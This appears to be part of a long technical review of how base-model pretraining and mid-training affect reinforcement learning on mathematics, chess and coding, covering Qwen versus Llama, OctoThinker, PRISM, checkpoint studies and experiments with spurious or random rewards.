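The base models already differed before training. Qwen2.5 3B showed all four habits more often than Llama 3.2 3B, and also more often than Llama 3.1 70B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. The larger Llama generally showed the habits more than the smaller one, but it still rarely backtracked. Greater size therefore helped a little, but much less than whatever Alibaba did in developing Qwen.

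To give Llama the habits, Gandhi and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that used chosen combinations of them. They fine-tuned Llama on a small set of these solutions and repeated the reinforcement learning. Every set that included backtracking produced large gains, and Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. In the runs with all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification, while the other two declined.

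Two control experiments make this more convincing. Llama might have improved just because it had learned to write longer answers, so the team also trained it on empty reasoning and on meaningless filler of the same length. Those versions ended at about 30 to 35 per cent, no better than plain Llama. The team also trained Llama on solutions that all showed the right habits but reached wrong answers, and this worked about as well as training on the correct set. Since there were no correct solutions to copy, Llama must have learned a way of searching, which reinforcement learning could then reward whenever it led to a right answer.

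The team next looked for the habits in ordinary pretraining text and found that backtracking and verification were rare in a sample of 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web pages. They sorted documents from one collection into two groups, one rich in the habits and one with few of them, and had Qwen2.5 32B rewrite both as questions with reasoning and answers. They then trained a separate copy of Llama on 8.3 million tokens from each group. After reinforcement learning on Countdown, the copy trained on the habit-rich text performed about as well as Qwen, while the other improved little.

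This is strong evidence that the habits cause the difference on Countdown, but weaker evidence that a base model must show them before RL on other tasks. Zeng and colleagues used a similar classification on olympiad problems and found that verification and backtracking in Mistral Small 24B rose from almost nothing to about half of its answers during zero RL. Qwen2.5 7B and 32B showed the habits from the start and used them about as often after training, yet still became more accurate. Reinforcement learning seems able to build up a habit that is very rare at first, provided the model gets enough problems right during training.

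Kou and colleagues' finding that models improve without writing "wait" does not necessarily conflict with this explanation, because counting words misses many instances of the habits. A model can check a solution by substituting it back into the equation without saying so. When Zeng and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Math 7B, typical reflection words stayed rare while GPT-4o detected a clear rise in the habits.

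### OctoThinker: more mathematics for Llama

Wang and colleagues tried to make Llama suitable for reinforcement learning on mathematics in general, and first recorded how it failed. Llama 3.2 3B learned to begin with a boxed final answer and then repeat itself until it hit the 4,096-token limit. It gained slightly on some tests and got worse on GSM8K. By contrast, Qwen2.5 3B wrote steadily longer and more coherent solutions.

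The difficulty of the training problems may have contributed to Llama's weak results. Wang and colleagues used levels 3 to 5 of MATH, the hard set on which Mistral 7B collapsed, and Llama might have done better on easier problems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) overstates the result when it says the method "failed entirely on Llama". Wang and colleagues saw small gains, and the larger Llama 3.1 8B doubled its average score when Zeng and colleagues trained it on easier problems.

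Wang and colleagues kept the training problems fixed and changed what Llama had read. They gave it 20 billion tokens of mid-training on different mixtures, each followed by reinforcement learning:

- **Mathematical web pages.** MegaMath-Web-Pro, a collection that a language model had cleaned up, led to large gains. A version of FineMath led to marginal ones, and the boxed answers and repetition returned. The Singapore team had more success with FineMath, but used a different prompt and a different version of GRPO.
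- **Questions with short solutions.** Making these a tenth of the mixture added nothing after reinforcement learning, until the team also included 1 per cent of instruction-following conversations.
- **Questions with long reasoning.** These added much more, but made training unstable. A more explicit prompt helped, as did raising the length limit in stages from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens.

More mid-training also helped. Checkpoints taken after 70 billion and 100 billion tokens scored about the same before reinforcement learning, but the later one did better afterward.

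For the final OctoThinker models, the team trained Llama on 200 billion tokens, nearly three quarters of them from a larger mathematical web collection. It then added 20 billion tokens in three versions: one with long reasoning, one with short solutions and one with both. The average scores on four mathematics tests, before any reinforcement learning, were:

| Size | Original Llama | After 200 billion tokens | With long reasoning | With short solutions | With both |
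|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 3.3% | 15.3% | 16.1% | 21.6% | 21.1% |
| 3 billion | 10.6% | 21.7% | 23.5% | 25.5% | 27.3% |
| 8 billion | 21.1% | 28.9% | 31.8% | 33.3% | 32.4% |

After 200 billion tokens, the 3-billion-parameter model scored about as well as the original 8-billion one. The long-reasoning version had the lowest base score of the three at this size, but it did best in reinforcement learning and finished about level with Qwen2.5 3B, with the other two slightly behind. The team trained only the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions with reinforcement learning, so they didn't show that the recipe closes the gap for larger models.

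These experiments show that training Llama on additional mathematical text can make it respond to reinforcement learning as Qwen does, but they don't prove that the same kind of text caused Qwen's response. Qwen is also a questionable standard for comparison, because some Qwen models improve even with random rewards.

### Mid-training as preparation for reinforcement learning

Later studies tested mid-training on more models and on tasks beyond mathematics. Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, gave seven base models with 3 to 24 billion parameters about 27 billion tokens each, a mixture of web text, mathematics, code, science and conversations. Here are the averages across mathematics, coding and science for three of them:

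| Base model | Original | After mid-training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5% | 21.1% | 29.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 9.2% | 25.1% | 35.1% |
| Granite 3.3 8B (from IBM) | 11.2% | 29.5% | 41.8% |

Without mid-training, these three models stayed near zero on AIME throughout reinforcement learning. Nvidia's Nemotron-H 8B made moderate progress even without mid-training, perhaps because its pretraining data included more mathematics.

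After mid-training, model size made little difference to mathematics scores. A Granite model with 3 billion parameters averaged 46.6 per cent on the mathematics tests, and Mistral Small, with 24 billion, averaged 47.0. Before mid-training, Mistral Small had averaged 9.5 per cent and Granite 13.3. Mistral Small remained better on general benchmarks.

The choice of mid-training data also mattered more than the choice of problems for reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning on mathematics and code alone, Granite 3.3 scored 52.9 per cent on a graduate-level science test when its mid-training data included science, and 35.5 per cent when they did not. Adding science problems to the reinforcement learning made almost no difference.

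The comparison with untreated base models probably exaggerates how much they needed mid-training. Runwal and colleagues selected the mathematics problems for reinforcement learning by testing the Granite model after mid-training and keeping those it solved exactly once in 16 attempts. An untreated base model would almost never solve such problems, and Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that easier ones would have helped.

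Mid-training also improved the models directly, and in all three rows of the table most of the improvement came before reinforcement learning began. The mixture contained many worked solutions and reasoning traces, so mid-training was partly a very large round of supervised training. It also had side effects, such as one version of Granite falling from 59.1 to 6.5 on a test of finding information in very long texts. Further training restored only part of that loss.

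*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used artificial reasoning tasks, which allowed exact control over the models' training data. With the same total computation, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 per cent on hard problems unlike those in training. Keeping computation equal matters because most other studies add mid-training without reducing other training, so their models get more training overall. The result may not carry over to models trained on web text.

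Mid-training can also hurt a model whose pretraining already included a lot of reasoning. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) reports that further reinforcement learning during mid-training led to higher rewards for Llama 3 8B later. But supervised mid-training made Alibaba's Qwen3 8B base model worse, and adding reinforcement learning only brought its average to 36.6 per cent, slightly above the original 35.7.

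In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents, which edit software and run commands over many steps. They mid-trained a 30-billion-parameter Nvidia model on up to 500 billion tokens. After identical supervised fine-tuning, mid-training raised the model's success rate from 60.7 to 64.5 per cent on a test of repairing real software, and from 55.8 to 62.8 per cent on a multilingual version. In a smaller experiment, natural software data alone added less than a percentage point on the first test, and most of the gain came from recordings of other AI agents at work.

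The benefit was modest, and Singhal and colleagues compared single runs. They also did not test whether the same number of tokens would have helped as much in longer pretraining or fine-tuning. Their reinforcement learning lasted only 20 steps, which was enough to show that the model kept its lead but not that it could learn more. Like Wang and colleagues, they found that tests of the base model did not reliably predict results after post-training.

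### The reply from the side of scale

Someone who believes that scale matters most could accept most of these results and still object that good data are a form of scale. Training computation grows with both parameters and tokens, so training on another 220 billion tokens takes more computation even if the model stays the same size. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, OctoThinker's 3-billion-parameter model needed about 46 petaflop/s-days of mid-training. OpenAI used 60 for reinforcement learning on InstructGPT, a model more than 50 times as large. For small models, a simpler final stage of training can therefore depend on an earlier stage that takes more computation.

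However, the amount of training data needed varies a lot with the aim. Gandhi and colleagues changed Llama's response on Countdown with 8.3 million tokens, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts typical mid-training at 100 to 500 billion. Runwal and colleagues found that the benefits for a 3-billion-parameter model largely levelled off between 15 and 27 billion tokens. Preparing a model for a narrow skill may therefore take much less data than preparing it for broad ability in mathematics.

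A more serious objection is that larger models wrote or edited much of the data. Llama 3.1 70B cleaned up OctoThinker's main web collection, and the long reasoning examples came from DeepSeek-R1 and similar models. Gandhi and colleagues used Claude and Qwen2.5 32B, and Singhal and colleagues used recorded outputs from teacher models. A small base model may be ready for reinforcement learning because a large one helped produce its training data. Wang and colleagues leave working without such teachers to future research.

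Help from a larger model isn't enough, though. Qwen2.5 32B rewrote both of Gandhi and colleagues' web collections, and only the one rich in checking and backtracking helped. A larger model may not always be necessary either. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) expands the 7,473 GSM8K training problems with up to 64 solutions each, and reports that reinforcement learning then worked better. But its main model was the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, which had already been through Meta's post-training.

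The experiments on Llama, like LIMO's comparison of two Qwen generations, rule out parameter count as the whole explanation. They leave open whether simpler post-training still had to wait for large models that could prepare this kind of data in bulk for small ones.

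## The view that simple reinforcement learning works early in pretraining

Researchers compared Qwen and Llama as finished models, which differed in ways that Alibaba and Meta have not disclosed. A more controlled way to test how strong a base model must be is to pretrain one model, save copies (*checkpoints*) along the way, and apply the same reinforcement learning to each. The copies have the same size and data mixture and differ only in the amount of pretraining.

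In one 2026 study, reinforcement learning clearly improved a language model that had barely begun pretraining. In another from the same year, which used chess, starting reinforcement learning early was a poor use of computation. The results are fairly compatible despite seeming to disagree, because the first study tested whether reinforcement learning helps at all and the second whether it helps more than further pretraining would.

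### Reinforcement learning after 4 billion tokens

For *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), Bansal, Mohri and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens. A common rule of thumb, from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, is that training on about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a pretraining compute budget. For this model, that would be about 20 billion tokens.

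The team took checkpoints throughout pretraining and trained three versions of each until the scores levelled off:

- one with GRPO alone, sampling 32 answers per problem and rewarding correct final answers, with a small extra reward for the right format
- one with supervised fine-tuning on a single worked solution to each problem
- one with supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO, the usual two-stage pipeline

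The problems came from OpenMathInstruct, where some are modeled on GSM8K and most on the harder MATH. The main experiment used the about 80,000 problems modeled on GSM8K.

After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, the checkpoint solved about 2 per cent of GSM8K's test problems in a single attempt. Reinforcement learning alone raised this to about 18 per cent. The model had trained on only a fifth of the text the Chinchilla rule recommends, and less than a thousandth of what Olmo 3 trained on. By 10 billion tokens, reinforcement learning alone beat supervised fine-tuning and matched the two-stage pipeline.

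The improvement from 2 to 18 per cent probably didn't come just from learning the answer format, because the team showed the untrained checkpoints eight worked examples with each question and showed the trained models none. The team used eight because the untrained checkpoints scored best with that number.

Even with a 2 per cent success rate, nearly half of the groups of 32 answers would contain at least one correct answer if every problem were equally hard. The real share was probably lower at first, because the model had no worked examples during training.

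How well the simple method compares with the two-stage pipeline depends on the quality of the supervised data. OpenMathInstruct averages about 23 solutions per problem, and when the team used all of them, supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning gave the best single-attempt scores. Bansal and colleagues regard one solution per problem as more realistic because good solutions are expensive. But a company that already has a strong reasoning model can generate solutions in bulk, as DeepSeek did for its distilled models. So reinforcement learning alone matched a pipeline with fairly modest supervised data.

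Reinforcement learning also preserved the model's general ability better. On six benchmarks outside mathematics, supervised fine-tuning lowered the average score by 4 to 8 percentage points, while reinforcement learning left it about the same. Averaging the two kinds of update at every training step preserved general ability too, and gave the best results when the model had 32 attempts at each problem, but it lowered single-attempt accuracy.

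### Lucky seeds, easy problems and selected data

The result at 4 billion tokens is a best case. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, the outcome depended heavily on the *random seed*, the number that determines chance events in a run, such as which answers the model samples. Some seeds produced large gains and others almost none. Bansal and colleagues left the failed runs out of their main figures. On an earlier project page, *RL Excursions during Pretraining* (2026), they say they ran the early checkpoints with four seeds and reported the best one.

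At 4 billion tokens, a good seed and a bad one had nearly identical reward curves on the training problems, so the team could not have spotted the failed run from its training reward. On held-out validation problems, the bad run earned only about 10 per cent of the maximum reward, all of it for correct formatting. The researchers suspect the model had memorised answers or learned superficial patterns. This unreliability disappeared by about 10 billion tokens, which is therefore a better estimate of when the method begins to work dependably in their set-up.

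The scores were also low. A score of 18 per cent on GSM8K is far below the 75 per cent that Mistral 7B reached in Zeng and colleagues' experiments.

When the team trained on the full collection and tested on the harder problems in MATH, reinforcement learning raised the checkpoints' scores by 5 to 10 points but never matched supervised fine-tuning, even at the end of pretraining.

The team tested whether sampling more answers per problem helps when correct ones are rare, using GSM8K-style problems that its base model solved at most 8 times in 64 attempts. Training with 64 answers per problem ended at about the same score as training with 5, but used much more computation. Zeng and colleagues had found that more answers helped Mistral Small, so the effect may depend on the model and the settings.

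The most important limit is that the pretraining text suited the task unusually well. About 20 per cent of it was mathematics, and it also included scientific papers, Stack Exchange and Flan's instruction tasks, so it looks much more like a mid-training mixture than ordinary web text. The 4-billion-token checkpoint had therefore been trained on something like 800 million tokens of mathematics. A typical web crawl might need to be many times as large to include that much.

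Two other disputes bear on these results. One is whether reinforcement learning widens or narrows the range of problems a model can solve, and the other is how much of a gain depends on the reward being correct. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) investigates the second by giving random rewards to checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B.

### A larger model or more mathematics

The weak results on MATH gave the team a reason to compare size with data directly. It pretrained two more models from scratch. One had 4 billion parameters and read the same 50 billion tokens. The other kept the original size but read an additional 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning, spread throughout pretraining. The table gives pretraining computation relative to the original model:

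| Model | Tokens per parameter | Pretraining computation | Gain on MATH from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 50 billion tokens | 50 | 1 | 5 to 10 points |
| 4 billion parameters, 50 billion tokens | 12.5 | 4 times as much | no larger |
| 1 billion parameters, 60 billion tokens | 60 | 1.2 times as much | much larger |

The 4-billion-parameter model scored higher than the small model both before and after reinforcement learning, but it did not improve more. Adding mathematics to the small model's training data was cheaper than increasing its size, and it made the gain from reinforcement learning much larger. Reinforcement learning alone then matched supervised fine-tuning on MATH. This is some of the best evidence that training data matter more than size, because one team controlled all the models' training data.

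This comparison calls for caution for two reasons. First, by the Chinchilla rule, the larger model should have been trained on 80 billion tokens, so it was undertrained for its size, while the small one was trained on far more than the rule recommends. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on enough text might have gained more. Second, the extra data resembled the test quite closely. They included about 1.1 billion tokens of solutions to MATH-style problems, and the team did not try adding 10 billion tokens of general text instead. The experiment shows that the right data are an efficient way to prepare a model for a known task, but it is weaker evidence about how to prepare one for tasks its developers have not anticipated.

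### Chess as a test bed

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, wanted to measure across many models how the benefit of reinforcement learning depends on pretraining. This would have been too expensive with ordinary language models, so they used chess. Each move takes only four tokens from a vocabulary of 81, a program can check every move, and even tiny models learn to play reasonably well.

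They pretrained models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess. The amount of text ranged from about 200 million to 52 billion tokens. Training then continued in two stages:

1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** The models learned to write out several possible continuations of a game before choosing one. A pretrained chess model had generated these continuations, and a verifier such as the chess engine Stockfish picked the best.
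2. **Reinforcement learning.** The models solved chess puzzles with GRPO. A model earned a reward of 1 if every move in its solution was correct, and 0 otherwise.

The main analysis covers 36 runs with models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters, each with a different combination of size and pretraining. Every model first went through supervised fine-tuning, so none of the runs tested zero RL. If anything, the fine-tuning should have helped the weak models. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) explains why with a simplified mathematical model. If a task takes $T$ decisions, each correct with probability $P$, and only a perfect sequence earns a reward, the chance of a reward is $P^T$. With 12 decisions, this is about 1 in 4,000 when $P$ is 0.5 and about 1 in 15 when $P$ is 0.8. Reinforcement learning therefore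 makes almost no progress at first and then speeds up, and a little supervised training shortens this slow phase. The paper reports the same pattern when the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 was trained on GSM8K.

### A law linking pretraining to reinforcement learning

Shen and colleagues summarised their runs in a formula that predicts a model's single-attempt score on puzzles of intermediate difficulty:

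$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

$$f(L) = a + b\,e^{-cL}, \qquad g(N,T) = d + m\log_{10} T + n\log_{10} N$$

Here $R$ is the score after reinforcement learning, $C$ is the computation used for that training, and $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount of $10^{20}$ operations. $N$ is the number of parameters and $T$ is now the number of pretraining tokens. $L$ is the *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly the base model predicts the next token in human games it has not seen. The remaining letters are constants fitted to the data.

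The first term, $f(L)$, is the score a model reaches with the reference amount of reinforcement learning, and it rises as the loss falls. Ranking the runs by pretraining loss gave almost the same order as ranking them by score after this much training, with a rank correlation of 0.99 in absolute value. The correlation was weaker, at 0.93, after much less reinforcement learning.

The second term describes how quickly the score rises. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning computation adds the same amount, $g$, which grows with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. Refitting the law with each model size left out in turn gave values between 0.016 and 0.019 for $m$, the coefficient of that logarithm. So if one model was pretrained on ten times as many tokens as another of the same size, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning computation raises its score by 1.6 to 1.9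 percentage points more. Having ten times as many parameters, with the same number of tokens, adds only 0.4 to 1.4 points to the gain.

Bansal and colleagues found something similar in mathematics. A larger model has a lower loss and so reaches a higher score, but more reinforcement learning improves it only slightly more than it improves a smaller model.

The law is quite accurate on runs it was not fitted to. Its typical error was about 2 percentage points when it used only a model's size and number of pretraining tokens. The error was close to 5 points when the team predicted the largest models from the smaller ones, so the law may be unreliable far beyond the models it covers. The straight-line relation also cannot hold indefinitely, since no score can exceed 100 per cent. Shen and colleagues present it as an approximation for the part of training before scores level off.

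Only the 20-million-parameter models were trained for long enough to show where their performance would level off. Their estimated ceilings ranged from 12 to 47 per cent, and models with a lower pretraining loss had higher ceilings. If the same is true of larger models, a developer cannot fully make up for weak pretraining with more reinforcement learning. This link between pretraining loss and ceiling is the study's best evidence for delaying reinforcement learning, though it rests on ten runs of one very small model.

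### How to divide a fixed budget

Developers with a fixed amount of computation have to choose between pretraining for longer and starting reinforcement learning sooner. Shen and colleagues compared these choices for each model size. At small budgets, using nearly all the computation for pretraining gave the best results, because additional reinforcement learning did not make up for a weaker base model. At larger budgets, further pretraining helped less and less, and it was better to use more of the computation for reinforcement learning. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent as the budget grew.

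The fitted law gives a similar result when model size can vary too. The best share rises from about 20 per cent at budgets where a 50-million-parameter model is best to about 28 per cent at budgets where a 680-million-parameter model is best. The exact percentages matter little, since quite different splits give almost the same score. These results are for single attempts, and when models had 16 attempts at each puzzle, more pretraining was often the better use of compute.

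Patel and colleagues reach a partly different conclusion using a mathematical model that also divides the budget among all three stages. Pretraining again takes the largest share, but the best share for reinforcement learning rises and then falls as the budget grows, possibly because supervised fine-tuning draws on the same budget in their model and longer fine-tuning improves the final result. Shen and colleagues used a fixed amount of fine-tuning, so any additional computation had to go to pretraining or reinforcement learning. The mathematical model represents each stage with a single-layer network, so it is more useful for explaining such effects than for predicting percentages.

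The chess percentages probably don't carry over to language models either. In chess, doubling the amount of pretraining text removes about 38 per cent of the loss that comes from having limited data, while the usual estimate for language is about 18 per cent. More pretraining therefore reduces loss further in chess, which could change the best split. A technical mistake may also have worsened the smallest models' results. Before fine-tuning, the team failed to make a planned adjustment to how the models represent positions in longer texts, and a later test showed that this adjustment helped small models most.

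### The same pattern in mathematics

Shen and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a language model. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model with the OLMo 2 architecture on 200 billion tokens, 70 per cent of them from a collection of mathematical web pages. They took 14 checkpoints between 10 and 200 billion tokens, fine-tuned each on about 860,000 worked solutions, and applied GRPO using problems from GSM8K, MATH and a harder collection.

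As in chess, checkpoints with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after reinforcement learning, and those trained on more text improved faster. At 200 billion tokens, the model had trained on about ten times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends, so pretraining kept improving the results of later training well past the usual stopping point.

This is encouraging support for the law, but it covers only one model size, so it can't test the part about parameters. The checkpoints also begin at 10 billion tokens, about where Bansal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had become reliable, so they don't show what happens at 4 billion. And because the training text was heavily mathematical, the result doesn't show what happens in a model trained mostly on ordinary web pages.

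### Some gain, or a gain worth its cost

A base model passes one threshold when reinforcement learning improves it at all, and a second when reinforcement learning improves it more than further pretraining with the same amount of computation would. The first threshold is lower, since reinforcement learning can help a little but still less than further pretraining.

Bansal and colleagues looked for the first threshold. They wanted to know how well each method does with enough computation, so they trained every version until it stopped improving and did not penalize methods for using more computation. Pretraining and reinforcement learning each took several days, while supervised fine-tuning took a few hours.

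By a rough calculation, the team would have done better to pretrain for longer before starting reinforcement learning, even though reinforcement learning worked. The GSM8K experiment was set to make ten passes through 80,000 problems with 32 answers to each, or about 26 million answers in total. By Shen and colleagues' accounting, reinforcement learning takes about ten operations per parameter for each token, compared with six in pretraining, because the model has to write the answers and a reference copy has to process them. If a question and its answer take 200 tokens together and the run completed all ten passes, it used about twice as much computation as the 4 billion tokens of pretraining before it. The same computation could have extended pretraining to more than 12 billion tokens, past the point where seeds stopped failing. The actual figure depends on the length of the answers, which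 is assumed here.

The chess study looked for the second threshold. Its statement that starting too early "gives limited gains" is compatible with the Harvard results, since limited gains are still gains. In both studies, more pretraining led to better scores after reinforcement learning, and neither found a point at which a useless method suddenly became useful.

The size of the gain from reinforcement learning is a poor guide to when a model has passed the second threshold, and a developer who looked only for the largest gain would stop pretraining too soon. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* used artificial tasks and found that reinforcement learning helped most when pretraining had included a limited number of difficult problems. In that case, it raised success on still harder problems by more than 22 percentage points, with 128 attempts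 allowed per problem. Models that had seen many more of the difficult problems in pretraining gained less but ended up with better scores.

These results count against the strict claim that simpler post-training had to wait for strong base models. With suitable training text, rewarding correct answers can improve a 1-billion-parameter model on easy mathematics, even when the model was trained on far less text than any commercial model of the period. The results support a weaker claim, that reinforcement learning was possible early but became a sensible use of a large budget only after the returns from pretraining had begun to diminish.

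The second threshold also depends on more than the base model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, takes a view close to the chess law in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that the many methods in modern AI mostly harness what pretraining produces, and that developers should track progress by *perplexity*, another way of expressing pretraining loss. But Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that when base-model perplexity is held fixed, the abilities of openly released reasoning models still rise about half as fast as those of the best open models overall. Better post-training methods therefore get more out of an equally good base model. Each such improvement makes it worthwhile to start reinforcement learning on a weaker model, so a threshold measured with 2026 methods may be too low for 2022 methods.

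## Random rewards: what improved and on which models

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model must be rewarded for correct answers to improve through reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when they rewarded answers at random, regardless of whether they were correct, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers.

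Much of the evidence for simple post-training comes from Qwen models. If those models improve under almost any reward, a successful run on one of them is weak evidence about the method, and perhaps also about what other base models need.

### Five rewards and one training procedure

The team applied GRPO to DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and each answer earned either 1 or 0. The team left out the KL penalty. A run took about a day on eight processors, and the main results come after 300 steps. Only the rule for giving the reward changed:

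- **Correct answer.** The final answer has to match the known solution, as in ordinary RLVR.
- **Majority vote.** Before training, the model answers each question 64 times. Its most common answer becomes the label, whether or not it is right.
- **Format.** Any answer that puts something inside a box earns the reward. Alibaba's default prompt asks for this box.
- **Wrong answer.** The team keeps only the questions on which the majority vote is wrong, and rewards answers that match the wrong label.
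- **Coin toss.** Each answer has a 50 per cent chance of earning the reward, whatever it contains.

Unlike the coin toss, the first four rewards all depend on what the model writes. Even a reward based on wrong labels can favour good work, because many wrong answers are close to the right one and come from mostly sound reasoning.

Shao and colleagues show that when a coin toss decides the reward, the expected advantage of every answer under GRPO is zero. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, so the coin toss makes a correct answer less likely as often as it makes it more likely. The coin-toss result therefore can't be explained by the model often being right and many of the rewarded answers being correct.

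### The gains on Qwen2.5-Math-7B

The model solved 49.4 per cent of MATH-500 before training. These are its scores halfway through and at the end:

| Reward | After 150 steps | After 300 steps | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 78.2% | 78.5% | 29.1 points |
| Majority vote | 76.4% | 76.5% | 27.1 points |
| Wrong answer | 73.6% | 73.5% | 24.1 points |
| Coin toss | 65.0% | 70.8% | 21.4 points |
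| Format | 71.4% | 63.2% | 13.8 points |

The random reward improved the model more slowly than the other rewards did. The format reward improved it quickly, but the model later lost more than a third of that gain, so the ranking of the rewards depends partly on when training stops. In Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, co-author Nathan Lambert reported smaller gains from an earlier version of the experiment: 24.6 points with rewards for correct answers and 15.8 with random rewards. The effect is large in both versions, but its exact size is uncertain.

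The improvement also didn't depend on rewarding answers with a probability of 0.5. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001 each eventually raised the score by 15 to 20 points. At 0.001, a group of 16 answers has about a 1.6 per cent chance of containing a rewarded one, so the model would learn from about one question on average in a batch of 64. With a probability of zero it learned nothing, as follows from GRPO's arithmetic.

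The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B benefited less from random rewards. It began to improve only after about 100 steps and gained 4.9 points on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), which are easier than AIME.

### Problems written after the models

The gap between correct and spurious rewards was wider on newer problems. On AIME 2024, correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15.3 points, the format reward by 10.3, and the wrong-answer and coin-toss rewards by 10.2 each. On AIME 2025, correct rewards did clearly better than the other rewards, which changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. The 2025 problems are newer than the training data of every model in the study.

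Shao and colleagues warn that differences below about two points may mean nothing on such small tests, even though they averaged over eight attempts. But a drop from about 10 points to between −0.4 and 4.5 is hard to dismiss as noise. They suspect that the newer problems are less like what Qwen saw in pretraining, so spurious rewards have less to bring out. Contamination of the older tests could also explain the drop.

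Only the correct reward clearly helped on the test that the models could not have seen, so either way, the result does not show that correct rewards are useless.

### The same rewards on other models

Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight more models: two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, four Llama models and two versions of OLMo 2. Four of the ten models show the range of results:

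| Model | MATH-500 before training | Rewards that clearly helped |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | All five |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | Correct, majority vote, format and wrong answer |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 36.8% | Correct and majority vote |
| OLMo 2 7B | 9.0% | Correct |

In this study, random rewards worked well on the Qwen models that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics. The paper reports that the general-purpose Qwen models improved clearly with all the other rewards, including the one for wrong answers, but it does not include random rewards in that statement. The common summary that random rewards work on Qwen is therefore too broad.

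A higher starting score cannot explain the whole pattern. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct began only about five points below Qwen2.5-7B, yet rewards for format or wrong answers did not help it. Models from the same family usually behaved alike, so the team attributed the differences to pretraining data. The Llama model had already been through Meta's post-training, while Qwen2.5-7B was a base model, so the comparison is imperfect. But the Llama base models did not gain from spurious rewards either.

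Another team confirmed the main contrast in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025). Using the same set-up, they found that random and wrong-answer rewards noticeably improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B but did little for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, or made it worse. The same rewards also added little to Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already post-trained. Shao and colleagues found that even correct rewards added little to Alibaba's post-trained models, and think those models had already gained most of what this training could give them.

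### Reasoning in code

Shao and colleagues read the models' answers to find out what the rewards had changed. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its answers to MATH-500. It could not run the code, so it predicted what the code would print and used the prediction in its answer. The researchers call this *code reasoning*.

The predictions could be very precise. When asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), the model wrote a short program and predicted that it would output 10.816653826391969, which is correct to the last digit. It then gave the exact answer, 3√13. When asked to write 999 in base six, however, it wrote a suitable program but predicted 4323 instead of 4343.

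Whether the model wrote code depended on how a question was worded. It still wrote code when the team changed the numbers in the base-six problem, but it worked in plain language when they rephrased the problem as a story about counting objects with only the digits 0 to 5. The researchers infer that the model had seen many similar problems with code solutions in pretraining.

Code went with higher accuracy in some models and lower accuracy in others. The last column of this table shows what happened when the team forced every answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python":

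| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Change when forced to use Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | +15.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | +24.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −19.4 points |
| OLMo 2 7B after SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −2.8 points |

(The paper also gives 35.0 per cent for the first model's accuracy without code, but only 28.0 fits its overall score of 49.4.)

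The accuracy columns are weak evidence on their own, because a model may choose code for problems that suit it, and the 40.0 per cent for OLMo is based on only about ten answers. The forced opening is a better test because it changes the method on the same problems. It raised the scores of both mathematics models and lowered those of the two Llama models in the comparison by 21.6 and 28.6 points. Qwen2.5-1.5B is the one exception to the pattern, since it never wrote code by itself but rose from 3 to 13 per cent.

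### How training changed the habit

Spurious rewards made code more common in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers. With most rewards, the share of answers containing code rose to about 90 per cent in the first 15 training steps. With the coin toss, the share rose more slowly but eventually reached 95.6 per cent. Accuracy rose along with code use. Averaged across the rewards, 58 per cent of the model's improvement came from problems on which it switched from plain language to code.

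Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, improved by using code less. It was bad at using code, and 94 per cent of its gain came from problems on which it stopped doing so. So the rewards moved each of these models towards the method that already worked better for it, whether or not that was code.

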